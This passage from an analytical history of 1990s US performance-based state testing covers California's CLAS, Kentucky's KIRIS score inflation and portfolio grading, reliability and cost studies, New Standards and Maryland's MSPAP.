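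Supporters of CLAS suspected that the real reason was the election. Wilson was running for a second term that November, and his education adviser, Maureen DiMarco, was running for state superintendent against a supporter of the test. Kirst and Mazzeo also note that Wilson's explanation had changed. In May he had emphasized the questions' content and the sampling errors, and only later did he focus on individual scores. But individual scores had already been his priority in 1991, and Hart's bill deleted the passage DiMarco cited as proof that they came first.

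The American Institutes for Research's *Learning from the Past* (2012) attributes the end of CLAS to both technical flaws and political controversy. The sampling errors were embarrassing, but they were probably the least important cause because the state was already correcting them. Objections to the test's content did more damage, because they made the test a political liability and reflected a wider distrust that new rules about questions could not remove. McDonnell (1997), in *The Politics of State Testing*, stresses that the curriculum behind the test was unfamiliar to most adults in the state, and argues that experts cannot develop such tests alone. Kirst and Mazzeo also cite hostility to government, since most critics directed their complaints at state officials.

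The demand for individual scores was the hardest to satisfy. The state could drop an offensive passage or score more papers within a year, but nobody knew how to get a reliable score for each student from one or two tasks. Kirst and Mazzeo trace the conflict to the 1991 law, which had promised more than any single test could deliver.

The replacement Wilson signed in 1995 supports this ranking. Districts would receive $5 per student to buy commercial tests that gave individual scores, and the state would develop a separate test for schools and districts, which the legislators who wrote the bill expected to include performance tasks. A review panel made up mostly of parents would check the questions. Some conservative opponents of CLAS attacked this plan too, and Education Week reported that conservatives were putting considerable pressure on Wilson to veto it. He signed it anyway, which suggests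 he could accept performance tasks as long as another test supplied individual scores. The comparison is imperfect because he had recently dropped out of the race for the Republican presidential nomination and had less to lose by disappointing conservatives.

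## Kentucky's school rewards and score inflation

Kentucky went further than Vermont or California by paying teachers bonuses when their school's scores rose. The scores went up quickly, and people argued for years about how much of the rise came from learning.

### Tests, bonuses and sanctions

In 1989, Kentucky's courts ruled the state's whole school system unconstitutional because it gave many children an inadequate education. The Kentucky Education Reform Act of 1990 rebuilt the system and called for a "primarily performance-based" test. The state first gave this test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), in 1992 to students in grades 4, 8 and 12.

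Students wrote answers to open-response questions and took part in "performance events", which included some group work. In an example from Education Week, students might plan a road trip across Kentucky and work out the mileage and the cost of food and gas. Students also built portfolios in writing and mathematics. According to Stecher, a writing portfolio held six pieces, including a personal narrative, a persuasive or informative piece, and a letter about the student's growth as a writer. Early versions of KIRIS also had multiple-choice questions, but the state did not count them in schools' scores.

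Graders rated each piece of work Novice (0 points), Apprentice (40), Proficient (100) or Distinguished (140). These points made up five-sixths of a school's index, and figures such as attendance and dropout rates made up the rest. The state expected every school to reach an index of 100 within 20 years.

Because schools started from very different levels, the state judged them on improvement over two-year cycles. Cunningham describes the rewards and penalties in *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*. Teachers in successful schools could receive up to $2,500 each. The lowest rating, "in crisis", put the staff on probation and let parents move their children to other schools. A "distinguished educator" sent by the state could then order teachers to change their methods, and those who refused could lose their jobs.

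Rewards were much more common than punishments. In the first cycle, 95 percent of schools improved and 40 percent earned a share of $26 million, according to the Chicago Reporter. Cunningham, a harsh critic of the program, counts only nine schools that were ever "in crisis" and no teachers dismissed on a distinguished educator's advice. But he says the threat alone frightened staff.

### Teachers grading their own schools' portfolios

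A testing company scored the other parts of KIRIS, but teachers scored the portfolios from their own schools. Callahan studied a group of Kentucky teachers in the second year of the writing portfolios and describes the portfolios as a state-mandated test of the teachers' own ability to teach, so these teachers were grading evidence about themselves.

Early audits found that the portfolio grades were too generous. The figures come from *Kentucky Portfolio Scoring Improves*, an article by FairTest, a group that campaigns against heavy reliance on standardized tests. After an audit of the 1992–93 portfolios, the state lowered scores by an average of more than 35 points on the 140-point scale. Writing portfolios counted for 14 percent of a school's index, so 35 portfolio points were worth about 5 index points, about as much as the average elementary school's index rose between 1993 and 1994.

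The state paid schools for improvement, so generous grading helped a school only if the grading became more generous over time, which made the school appear to improve.

Vermont's teachers, who had no money at stake, had shown little sign of favoring their own students. The contrast suggests that Kentucky's rewards influenced the grading, though the two programs also differed in their rubrics and training. Kentucky's teachers need not have been dishonest, because portfolios often fall between two levels, and a teacher who gives every such student the benefit of the doubt will raise the average.

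The state redesigned its training and began to audit schools regularly. Wei and colleagues, relying partly on Stuart Kahl, who founded the company that ran the test, report that scoring error fell by half within a year. FairTest's figures also show a large improvement. In a later audit of 6,592 portfolios from 100 schools, independent readers agreed with the school's score 76.8 percent of the time in schools chosen at random and 73.1 percent in schools chosen because their scores looked suspicious. The state lowered the average score by about 5 points in the randomly chosen schools and 11 in the suspicious ones. The rewards were still in place, so training and audits can evidently offset much of the temptation to grade generously, although the remaining errors still favored the schools.

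A panel of testing experts commissioned by the legislature concluded that KIRIS as a whole was not reliable enough to decide which schools deserved rewards or penalties (Harp, 1995, *Ky. Student Assessments Called 'Seriously Flawed'*). The panel wanted the state to leave portfolio scores out of the index and to stop teachers from scoring portfolios from their own schools. Koretz, who had led RAND's studies in Vermont, was a member.

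The panel objected to more than generous grading. In 1993–94, two graders' total scores for the same writing portfolio correlated at only about 0.7. The panel also checked whether scores from different parts of KIRIS were related as expected. Writing portfolio scores, for example, should agree better with scores on another writing test than with mathematics scores. The panel did not find the pattern convincing.

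State officials accepted 10 of the panel's 12 recommendations but kept the portfolios in the index. The program's technical advisers thought the improved writing scores were good enough. Thomas Boysen, the departing education commissioner, complained that the panel had called the tests flawed without saying how flawed they were. His criticism was fair, but a state that pays out $26 million based on test scores should be able to show that the scores are accurate.

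### The problem of comparing years

Rewards for improvement require scores that mean the same thing each year. On a multiple-choice test, the state can repeat some questions among many new ones. If this year's students do no better than last year's on the repeated questions, but do much better on the new questions than last year's students did on the ones they replaced, the new questions are probably easier, and the state can adjust the scores.

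This is much harder with performance events. Each student does very few of them, and a task like the road trip is easy to remember and describe to next year's class. Some students will have practiced the task if the state reuses it, but if the state replaces it, a higher average could mean either better students or an easier task.

Kentucky gave its 1992–93 tests again in 1993–94, and officials considered the performance events reliable enough to count toward the first rewards. But the state could not make sound comparisons in later years and dropped the events in 1996, the year by which the original law had called for KIRIS to be entirely performance-based. Some schools that had narrowly missed their goals challenged the decision, because scores from the events would have earned them a reward or taken them off the "in crisis" list.

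Improvement is also harder to measure than a school's level, even when the tests are equally difficult. If chance typically moves a school's two-year average by 3 points (an invented figure), the typical error in the difference between two such averages is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. For comparison, the average elementary school's index rose by only about 5 points per two-year cycle, from 33.4 in 1992 to 48.8 in 1998.

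KIRIS made chance matter even more by basing each new goal on a school's latest results. A school that normally scored 40 might reach 46 with an unusually strong group of fourth-graders, and then have to beat 46 with an ordinary group. Cunningham says that most of the schools "in crisis" had simply done too well in the previous cycle.

### KIRIS gains and other tests

The best check on KIRIS was whether Kentucky's students also improved on tests that carried no rewards for their schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared KIRIS scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students, and the ACT, a college entrance exam. According to Wei and colleagues, KIRIS scores rose dramatically, but Kentucky's NAEP gains were about the same as the nation's and statistically indistinguishable from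 those of most other states. ACT scores did not rise similarly between 1992 and 1995, though the ACT is the weaker check because students who don't plan to go to college often skip it.

KIRIS and NAEP both tested fourth-grade reading in 1994 and 1998, so their results can be compared directly. The KIRIS figures below come from Cunningham's tables, and the NAEP averages from Wise's *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (1999).

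| Kentucky fourth-grade reading | 1994 | 1998 | Approximate gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRIS, students at Proficient or above | 11% | 33% | 0.8 |
| NAEP, average score | 211.6 | 217.5 | 0.17 |

Dividing each gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores are spread, puts the two tests on a common scale. The standard deviation on NAEP was about 35 points, judging by Wise's calculations, so the gain of 5.9 points is 0.17 standard deviations. The KIRIS figure is a rough estimate that assumes a bell-shaped distribution with a constant spread. Under those assumptions, the cutoff is 1.23 standard deviations above the average when 11 percent of students score above it, and 0.44 when 33 percent do. The average therefore rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, more than four times the NAEP gain.

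Most of the KIRIS increase happened in a single year, when the share of Proficient readers rose from 11 percent in 1994 to 30 percent in 1995. Better teaching is unlikely to have caused such a sudden change. Test preparation, an easier test, or more lenient scoring may have contributed. Without reliable comparisons between years, the state could not tell these causes apart.

Cunningham reports that Koretz and Barron found that students did better on reused KIRIS questions than on new ones, which suggests that teachers were preparing them for particular questions. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

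Some gains required very little learning. Cunningham argues that many students had left answers blank, and that schools persuaded them to write something. An answer that moved from Novice to Apprentice earned 40 points, so a school's score in a subject rose by 10 points if a quarter of its students made that move.

Kentucky's teachers assigned more writing and problem solving, as reformers had hoped. But students can also rehearse the format of an open-ended question, and teachers can concentrate on whatever earns points. After the state split elementary testing between two grades, many fourth-grade teachers spent more time on reading, writing and science, which the state tested in that grade. Many fifth-grade teachers shifted toward mathematics and social studies for the same reason. The open-ended format did not stop the rewards from affecting how teachers prepared students and graded portfolios.

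Koretz told Wei and colleagues that a test is easier to teach to when its content and format are predictable. A state can make its tasks less predictable, but it then has to pay for new ones, and scores become harder to compare between years.

### Kahl's defense of the gains

Kahl rejects the charge that teachers were gaming the test. He concedes that familiarity with the format explains the first gains, but argues that the higher scores reflected students' abilities better than the original scores did. His main evidence is that Kentucky was one of only five states whose fourth-grade scores had risen by five points or more on the 1998 NAEP reading test. Kentucky moved from 18th of 34 states to 11th of 39.

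Critics answered that Kentucky had left more students with disabilities out of NAEP. The share of students excluded rose from 3.9 percent in 1994 to 8.9 percent in 1998. The Educational Testing Service, which ran NAEP, recalculated the gain under very pessimistic assumptions and found that it was no longer statistically significant.

Wise, who also did research for the state, then estimated how the excluded students would have scored by matching them to KIRIS results. After adding back enough of them to restore the 1994 exclusion rate, Wise still found a gain of 5.1 to 5.4 points. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) quotes an objection from Richard Innes, an airline pilot and persistent critic of the state's education policies. Innes estimated that three-fourths of the excluded students had received help on KIRIS that NAEP did not allow, such as having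 the questions read aloud.

Wise's own data suggest that Innes had a point. The students with disabilities who took NAEP averaged about 177, but Wise's method implies an average of about 200 for those excluded. If the excluded students would also have averaged 177, including them would lower the state average by about 2.1 points and leave a gain of 3.8. That gain is about 1.75 times its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real improvement. The 177 average comes from only 52 students, so this estimate is rough too.

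Kahl is probably right that fourth-graders' reading improved, but this doesn't validate the KIRIS gains. Even the full NAEP gain was much smaller than the one on KIRIS, and it covers only one subject in one grade. His point about familiarity is also an argument against the rewards, because the state paid schools for improvement. If the first scores were too low because students didn't know the format, later scores could be more accurate even though the improvement was mostly not learning.

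### The end of KIRIS and the survival of the writing portfolio

*Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that the state announced gains in every subject in December 1997. By then the company that ran the test had lost its contract. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, a computer error had made some schools' scores too low, and the state had to pay additional rewards after correcting it. In January 1998, Education Week described a report to legislators that could delay the next rewards by at least two years, though the report did not recommend scrapping the test.

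Cunningham says senators received a flood of calls, mostly from teachers, asking them to fix or abolish KIRIS. Legislators from both parties had turned against the 1990 reforms while competing for control of the legislature. Policymakers also wanted scores for individual students, as Governor Wilson had in California, but KIRIS used matrix sampling and was not designed to provide them. The state brought back multiple-choice questions in KIRIS's last year, which made individual reports possible, but Wei and colleagues think this came too late to save the program.

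In April 1998, Governor Paul Patton signed the law that replaced KIRIS with the Commonwealth Accountability Testing System (CATS). Multiple-choice questions counted for a third of the score in each subject, and the label "in crisis" disappeared. Most other features stayed, including open-response questions, writing portfolios and rewards. Kahl says that mainly the name changed, and Cunningham, who disliked both tests, largely agrees.

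CATS also created new levels within Novice and Apprentice, worth up to 26 points in Novice and 80 in Apprentice. The average elementary index rose from 48.8 in 1998 to 60.0 in 1999. Cunningham attributes the increase to the new scoring rather than to better student work.

Wei and colleagues consider portfolios the technically weakest part of KIRIS, but the writing portfolio lasted until 2008 or 2009 (they give both dates). Teachers, school leaders and legislators liked it, and teachers believed it greatly improved students' writing. In the six years for which Cunningham gives both results, between 13 and 23 percent of elementary students reached Proficient or above on the portfolio, compared with 2 to 5 percent on a writing task done as a test. Students could revise their portfolios and get help with them, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from generous grading.

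The state was still auditing portfolios in 2005–06. A 2008 blog post, *Audit shows CATS assessment challenges*, says the results showed a need for better training and might mean that "close calls get bumped up". By then, the state had replaced the single portfolio score with separate scores for content, structure and conventions in each piece, to give schools more feedback on students' writing.

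## Why reliable individual scores cost so much

California's test and Kentucky's KIRIS both ended amid demands for individual scores that neither had met in time. Better-trained graders would not have been enough to meet those demands. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) recall in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that researchers at first worried about inconsistent graders, but found that trained graders agreed well when all the students did the same tasks. However, a child who did well on one task often did badly on the next, so an accurate score needed many tasks.

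### A formula for tasks and graders

Shavelson and colleagues used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three coauthors had set out in a 1972 book. (Cronbach later chaired California's review panel.) The theory treats a student's score as a sample of all the scores the student might have got with other tasks, days and graders. To find out how misleading one score can be, a researcher has the same students do several tasks, has several people grade all the work, and calculates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as the task or the grader.

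The results make it possible to predict the reliability of a test that nobody has given yet:

reliability = V_p / (V_p + V_pt/n_t + V_e/(n_t × n_r))

Here n_t is the number of tasks and n_r is the number of graders who read each task. The V terms are variances, or average squared distances from the mean. V_p is the variance between people in their average performance over all possible tasks. V_pt comes from different people doing well on different tasks, such as a student who is good with circuits but not with insects. V_e is the remaining error, which includes differences in how two graders read the same answer.

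Extra tasks shrink both error terms, but extra graders shrink only the last one.

The formula applies to ranking students who all did the same tasks. It leaves out task difficulty and grader strictness because these affect everyone equally. A test with a fixed pass mark has to account for them, so it needs more tasks.

### Paper towels, mystery boxes and sow bugs

In the science study, 186 fifth- and sixth-graders did three hands-on tasks. They compared how much water three paper towels absorbed, used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six closed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry and light or dark surroundings. Graders scored each task out of six points, considering the students' methods as well as their conclusions.

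Shavelson and colleagues compared part of this study with four others. In a mathematics study, sixth-graders had to describe a rectangle over the telephone so that a friend could draw it. In a voluntary California science test from 1989–90, students spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one station, they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. The other two studies came from the armed forces, where retired noncommissioned officers watched riflemen and ships' mechanics at work. Two or three people graded each task.

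| Study | People | Tasks | Share of variance from people doing better on some tasks | Reliability with one task and one grader | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on science | 50 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 5 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy mechanics | 26 | 11 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 35 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

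In all five studies, the variance from graders was zero or negligible. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained grader might be enough.

If one task has a reliability of r, the formula gives 4 × (1 − r)/r as the number of tasks needed to reach 0.80. For the hands-on science tasks, r is 0.15, so the number is 4 × 0.85/0.15, or about 23. The published numbers in the last column match this calculation, apart from rounding, in every study except the one of riflemen, where the calculation gives about 29 tasks and the published number is 35.

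California built its test to fit the state's own science guidelines, and the tasks still gave inconsistent results. So did the six mystery boxes, which were nearly the same task repeated. Shavelson and colleagues cited both cases in reply to reformers who argued that the tasks only looked inconsistent because "science" was too broad a subject or because the tasks weren't similar enough. They also pointed out that multiple-choice science tests typically need about 40 questions to be reliable, so it is no surprise that two or three tasks are too few.

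Some of the inconsistency came from the day of testing rather than the task. A group of 26 students did the paper towel and sow bug tasks in May and again in October. The largest share of the variance, 59 percent, came from students doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Stable differences between students accounted for only 4 percent. The group was small and its scores were high and similar, which makes any test look unreliable. But a study with a single testing day can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the day, so some of the 82 percent in the table may be day-to-day variation.

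Cheaper versions of the tasks were only a partial solution. When graders read students' notebooks instead of watching them work, their scores correlated with those from direct observation at 0.84 for the mystery boxes task and 0.71 for the bugs task. Scores from computer simulations and short written questions agreed much less with those from observation. A state could therefore save money by grading notebooks, but short questions would partly measure something else.

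### The New Standards mathematics tasks

The New Standards Project tested the same idea on a much larger scale. The National Center on Education and the Economy and a research center at the University of Pittsburgh ran it, with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation. Its partners were 18 states and 6 school districts, which together enrolled nearly half of the country's public school children. The project was meant to give them a shared exam and portfolios, so that each could judge its students against the same standard.

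*Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) analyzed a trial of 28 tasks with 20,393 students. The long tasks took one to three hours each. About 150 people, mostly teachers and curriculum supervisors, met in Snowbird, Utah, to score the work. To qualify, they had to match the official scores on 16 of 20 sample papers, and 94 percent did.

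On all but one of the long tasks, two graders gave the same score on a 4-point scale between 60 and 75 percent of the time. The lower figure is no better than the agreement rate among Vermont's mathematics teachers in 1992. But disagreement between graders was a smaller problem than the variation in children's performance from task to task. In one group of 54 fourth-graders, three graders' scores for the same long task correlated at between 0.72 and 0.81. The correlations between scores on that task and scores on another long task ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, so a child's score on one was almost no help in predicting their score on the other.

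Linn and colleagues divided the tasks into bundles and had small groups of students do every task in a bundle. The table shows the formula's results using the published variances for two fourth-grade bundles.

| | Bundle 8 | Bundle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| V_p (between pupils) | 0.343 | 0.110 |
| V_pt (pupils better on some tasks) | 0.356 | 0.382 |
| V_e (remaining error) | 0.161 | 0.297 |
| Reliability with one task, one grader | 0.40 | 0.14 |
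| Reliability with one task, two graders | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Reliability with two tasks, one grader each | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Reliability with one task, unlimited graders | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Tasks needed for 0.80 with one grader | about 6 | about 25 |

For two tasks in bundle 8, for example, the calculation is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.356/2 + 0.161/2), or 0.57.

Doubling the graders and doubling the tasks both mean paying for two readings per student, but doubling the tasks makes the score far more reliable. Whenever V_pt is larger than V_e, as it was in five of the six bundles of long tasks, two tasks with one grader each give a more reliable score than one task with an unlimited number of graders. However, a second task also takes more of the student's time.

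The two bundles had similar task problems, and the gap between them arose mainly because pupils' average performance varied much less in bundle 4. Only 49 and 40 pupils did these bundles, so the exact figures are uncertain. The general pattern is more trustworthy because it appeared in analyses of nine collections of tasks.

New Standards also needed more tasks than the table suggests, because it planned to judge students against a fixed standard, so differences in task difficulty counted as error. Even the most favorable bundle then required 8 long tasks and two graders to reach a reliability of 0.80. Most bundles would have needed 11 or 12 long tasks to give 95 percent confidence that a student's score was within half a point of the right one on the 4-point scale. At one to three hours per task, that is at least 11 hours of testing in one subject.

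Shorter questions produced reliable scores in less time. The trial included one-hour forms with four short problems, each marked right or wrong, and about four of these forms were enough for a reliability of 0.80. A student's score on a short form also tended to predict performance on a long task better than another long task did. The long tasks may still have been better lessons, but they were an inefficient way to measure individual students.

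New Standards changed its exam accordingly. *The 1994 Mathematics Reference Examination* (New Standards, 1996) describes tasks of 5, 15 and 45 minutes. About 30,000 students each spent 90 minutes on the exam, and different students did different tasks. New Standards could report results only for the partnership as a whole, but it promised individual scores in future years.

### Why school averages are cheaper

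Shavelson and colleagues also used the California science data to study school averages. To rank schools with a reliability of about 0.80, a state would need 100 students per school to do 5 tasks each, or 25 students to do 10.

Matrix sampling can reduce the work further. Suppose that 100 students in a school each do just one of ten tasks, with one grader. The published variances are 0.07 between schools, 0.23 between students in the same school, 0.07 from schools doing better on some tasks, 0.43 from students doing better on some tasks, 0.01 from schools getting different treatment from different graders on a task, and 0.14 for the remaining error. Variation between students shrinks by a factor of 100, and variation between tasks by a factor of 10:

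0.23/100 + 0.07/10 + 0.43/100 + 0.01/10 + 0.14/100 = 0.016

The reliability is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.016), or about 0.81, with 15 minutes of testing per student. Ranking the same students individually would take 8 tasks, or two hours, and Shavelson and colleagues say a dependable individual score takes 2.5 hours of testing. The reliability estimate relies on only 15 schools, and comparing schools with a fixed standard takes more tasks, but the difference in testing time is so large that better data would probably not eliminate it.

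### Twenty times the price

In *The Cost of Science Performance Assessments in Large-Scale Testing Programs*, Stecher and Klein (1997) calculated the cost of developing, administering and scoring hands-on science tasks, using a field trial with more than 2,000 fifth- and sixth-graders. According to the summary in FairTest's *Costs, Values and Uses of Performance Assessment*, they found that a test with a reliability of at least 0.80 for individual scores would cost about 20 times as much as a multiple-choice test.

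Hands-on science tests are especially expensive because they need equipment. Stecher and Klein estimated that they cost about three times as much as open-ended writing tests. Using cheaper equipment, and classroom teachers instead of specially trained staff, could cut the cost by up to half but might produce worse data.

When scores are for a class or school rather than for individual students, performance tasks and multiple-choice questions are almost equally reliable for the same amount of testing time. An hour of performance testing still costs more, but the state no longer has to pay for extra hours for every student. This result supports FairTest's campaign for states to use performance tests on samples of students, but the factor of 20 does not, which is a reason to trust the summary.

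For *Student Testing* (1993), GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, surveyed state testing officials and a random sample of school districts about what tests had cost in the 1990–91 school year. In six states where districts gave both kinds of test, multiple-choice tests cost an average of $16 per student and performance tests $33. GAO warned that $33 may be too low for a pure performance test. Only one of the 11 performance tests had no multiple-choice questions, and on average performance questions took up just 46 percent of the testing time. GAO also compared the tests as states gave them, whether or not they were reliable enough for individual scores, so its factor of two doesn't contradict Stecher and Klein's factor of 20.

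The other figures in the table come from Wei and colleagues and from Stecher's review of portfolios. None has been adjusted for inflation.

| Test | Year | Cost | What the cost covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests in six states | 1990–91 | $16 per student | Buying or developing the test, plus staff time | GAO |
| Performance tests in the same states | 1990–91 | $33 per student | The same | GAO |
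| California, CLAS | 1993–94 | About $30 per student | Scoring | Wei and colleagues |
| Vermont portfolios | Early 1990s | At least $13 per portfolio | Scoring | Stecher |
| Kentucky, KIRIS | 1991 | About $6,294 per task | Development, as first budgeted | Wei and colleagues |
| New Standards | 1993 | $14,480 to $14,780 per task | Development, including very large trials | Wei and colleagues |

New Standards' tasks look especially expensive because the project tried them out on 198,000 students. With a more typical trial of 5,000, each task would have cost about $5,400 to $5,500, a little less than a Kentucky task.

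A state pays for a task once, so a $6,294 task given to 50,000 students costs 13 cents per student. The cost of scoring per student doesn't shrink this way, because every additional student produces more work to read. At $30 per student, scoring all the work of the roughly one million students who took CLAS in 1993 would have cost about $30 million, which helps explain why California scored only a sample.

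### Teachers' time

Much of the cost never appeared in a state's testing budget. GAO estimated that a test of any kind cost an average of about $15 per student, more than $10 of which was for state and local staff time. *A Conceptual Framework for Analyzing the Costs of Alternative Assessment* (Picus, 1994) also predicted that personnel would be the largest expense in any testing program. *Alternative Assessment Programs* (Picus and Tralli, 1998) estimated the value of the time that local school staff in Kentucky and Vermont spent on the tests in 1995–96, and found that the full cost was considerably higher than state spending alone.

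Stecher reports that Vermont teachers spent an average of 12 hours on preparation, 14 hours of class time and 5 hours on scoring for mathematics portfolios. He describes these as monthly hours in his text but as weekly hours in his table heading. The monthly reading makes more sense because it comes to about seven hours a week, close to the six that Vermont teachers reported in 1992.

California paid its graders $100 a day, or $12.50 an hour if the day was eight hours. At that rate, five hours of scoring a month over a nine-month school year is worth roughly $560, or $22 per student in a class of 25. That is more than the $13 the state spent to have a portfolio scored centrally. With preparation time included, the total is about $77 per student, though teachers would have used some of that time to prepare other lessons anyway.

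### Could the states afford it?

Wei and colleagues write that high costs were a major reason the 1990s programs ended, but those costs were small relative to school spending. GAO found that testing took up about half of 1 percent of the average district's budget, and rarely more than 1 percent of any district's. Doubling the cost of every test would have raised the average to about 1 percent.

In *The Cost of Accountability*, Hoxby (2002) goes further and argues that the expense is too small to worry about. Hoxby writes that even the most expensive state programs generally cost less than a quarter of 1 percent of spending per pupil, which averaged $8,157 in 2000–01. Kentucky's program, which still included writing portfolios, cost $16.57 per pupil, or 0.2 percent. Maryland's and Delaware's programs were exceptions, at $24.26 (0.3 percent) and $34.02 (0.4 percent).

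Hoxby says that even the most generous accounting could not make these programs look expensive. But Hoxby's figures come from state budgets and test companies' revenues, so they leave out most of the teachers' time that Picus and Tralli counted. They also divide the cost among all of a state's pupils, while GAO's figures are per student tested. Still, adding roughly $77 for Vermont teachers' time to Kentucky's $16.57 gives only about $94, or a little over 1 percent of spending per pupil, so Hoxby is probably right that states could afford such programs.

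States had a cheaper option, which mattered more than whether they could afford performance tests. A legislature that wanted a score for every child could get one from a commercial multiple-choice test, and in 1995 California offered districts $5 per student to buy such tests. To justify a performance test, officials had to show that it was worth several times as much, and the best evidence for its benefits came from surveys of teachers and principals.

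A performance test was also less likely to replace a test schools already paid for. GAO estimated that a national multiple-choice test would cost $160 million a year and a national performance test $330 million. Most districts would drop an existing test if the new one duplicated it, so the multiple-choice test would add $42 million to total spending. The performance test would add $209 million, because few districts had a similar test to drop.

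Classroom time may have been a tighter limit than money. In 1990–91, the average student spent less than four hours actually taking tests given to a whole grade. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a dependable individual score in science alone would take 2.5 hours. At that rate, four subjects would take ten hours. With New Standards' original long tasks, a dependable score in mathematics would have taken at least eight hours.

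### How New Standards lost its performance tasks

New Standards tried to make performance tests cheaper by sharing the cost among states. In GAO's data, the cost per student fell as states tested more students and gained experience, which gave some reason for optimism. Member states paid between $100,000 and $500,000 a year, depending on their size, and grants from foundations and the federal government covered the rest.

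In January 1997, Education Week reported that Delaware, Kentucky and Vermont were members of the New Standards project, although Massachusetts had left the year before. The project had also developed the standardized tests that Vermont was about to add to its portfolios.

But its exams remained expensive. States paid $10 per student to buy and score the mathematics exam, $12 for English and $14 for science, or $36 for all three. In GAO's survey, states and districts had paid an average of about $4 per student for a test that typically covered four or five subjects. More members could share the cost of writing a task, but each new student added papers for people to grade.

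The states' dues could not sustain New Standards once the initial grants ran out. By then, a testing company had bought the rights to develop and sell the exams. Lauren Resnick, who had co-directed the project, told Wei and colleagues in 2012 that the company did not expect to profit from the performance tasks. The company stopped working on them, and nobody else paid to continue.

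## Maryland and Connecticut under the federal testing law

New Standards ran out of people willing to pay for its performance tasks, but for 11 years Maryland funded a test made up entirely of such tasks. The Maryland School Performance Assessment Program (MSPAP) also had a better technical record than the tests in Vermont, California and Kentucky. The state ended it in 2002, soon after the No Child Left Behind Act became law. Connecticut was under the same law and kept written answers in its tests for another decade.

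### Nine hours of tasks

Every spring, Maryland tested students in grades 3, 5 and 8 for nine hours over five days on reading, writing, language usage, mathematics, science and social studies. The test had no multiple-choice questions. Each task had several questions on one theme and often covered more than one subject. In science, students might carry out an experiment in a group and then individually answer questions about the data.

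*Psychometric Review of the Maryland School Performance Assessment Program (MSPAP)* (Hambleton, Impara and colleagues, 2000) explains that Maryland divided about 20 tasks per grade among three booklets. Each student got one booklet at random and did six or seven tasks. This design, called matrix sampling, was meant to measure schools. Graders placed students at one of five levels, with level 1 the highest, and the state rated a school satisfactory if at least 70 percent of its students reached level 3. High-scoring schools could earn cash, and schools with repeatedly low scores faced state intervention.

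Steve Ferrara, who directed Maryland's program, recalls in the National Research Council's *State Assessment Systems* (2010) that only 11 months passed between the first planning and the first test. Some teachers who had never taught science had to lead students through experiments. Even so, the program soon had a good reputation. In 1995, Education Week quoted an admirer saying that Maryland had good people and hadn't "oversold" the test.

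Opinions differed on whether Maryland's test changed teaching. *Perceived Effects of the Maryland School Performance Assessment Program* (Koretz, Mitchell and colleagues, 1996) found that large majorities of teachers and principals thought it had improved instruction at least somewhat, though teachers had mixed views of it as a test. But Wei and colleagues cite a 1998 study of Maine and Maryland that found little change in classrooms. Its researchers blamed this mainly on a lack of matching lesson materials and training.

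### What the reviewers found in 2000

The Abell Foundation, a private funder, paid Hambleton and three other testing specialists to review MSPAP. The reviewers called many of its procedures state of the art and concluded that its scores were reliable enough to judge schools.

They approved of how the state trained its graders. In the summer of 1998, more than 800 Maryland teachers scored about 288,000 booklets. To qualify, a teacher had to match the official scores at least 70 percent of the time on one of three practice sets. In later checks against official scores, average agreement ranged from 71 to 97 percent and was mostly between 80 and 90.

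The reviewers also praised Maryland's method of comparing one year's results with the next, a problem Kentucky had failed to solve. Maryland gave one of the previous year's booklets to about 2,500 students and compared their results with those of similar students who took the new booklets. It also had current graders rescore 1,500 papers from the year before to correct for any change in strictness. One weakness, also found in Kentucky, was that about two-thirds of each year's tasks had appeared before.

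The reliability coefficients for individual students were generally around 0.85, and around 0.70 for writing. These look much better than the figures for single tasks in other states, but they measured only whether students who did well on some questions in a booklet also did well on the others. One teacher graded all of a student's answers in a subject, so a general impression could have influenced every score, as in Vermont. The coefficients also don't show how the student would have done with a different booklet.

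The standard errors are more informative. In third-grade reading, a student needed 530 points to reach level 3, and in one booklet the standard error at that point was 15. A student who scored 530 therefore had about a two-in-three chance of having a true score between 515 and 545. The largest standard error, at the top level of eighth-grade reading, was 76 points, which was more than the standard deviation of all students' scores (about 50).

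School results were more precise, but only for large schools. If half the students in a group of 270 reached level 3 in eighth-grade reading, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from about 45 to 55 percent. For 30 third-graders in writing, it ran from about 34 to 66 percent. Year-to-year changes were even less certain, as in Kentucky. For the group of 30, the 90 percent margin of error for a one-year change was about 23 points in either direction. The reviewers thought it inappropriate to report yearly gains without explaining their limits.

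They mainly criticized the state for having too little evidence of validity. They saw no direct evidence that the tasks measured higher-level thinking, and suspected that students who wrote well had an advantage in every subject. They wanted the state to drop the group activities, since a student's score could depend on classmates. They also thought the checks on graders might look too favorable, because every check took place on a scheduled morning, when graders were fresh.

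A separate panel of subject specialists was more critical, finding many rubrics so vague that similar answers could get very different scores. It also said that answers beginning "I think" or "I feel" sometimes scored higher than correct ones. The two panels disagreed too much to write a joint summary. MSPAP's good technical record is therefore mostly evidence that its procedures were sound, and it is less certain that the test measured the right things.

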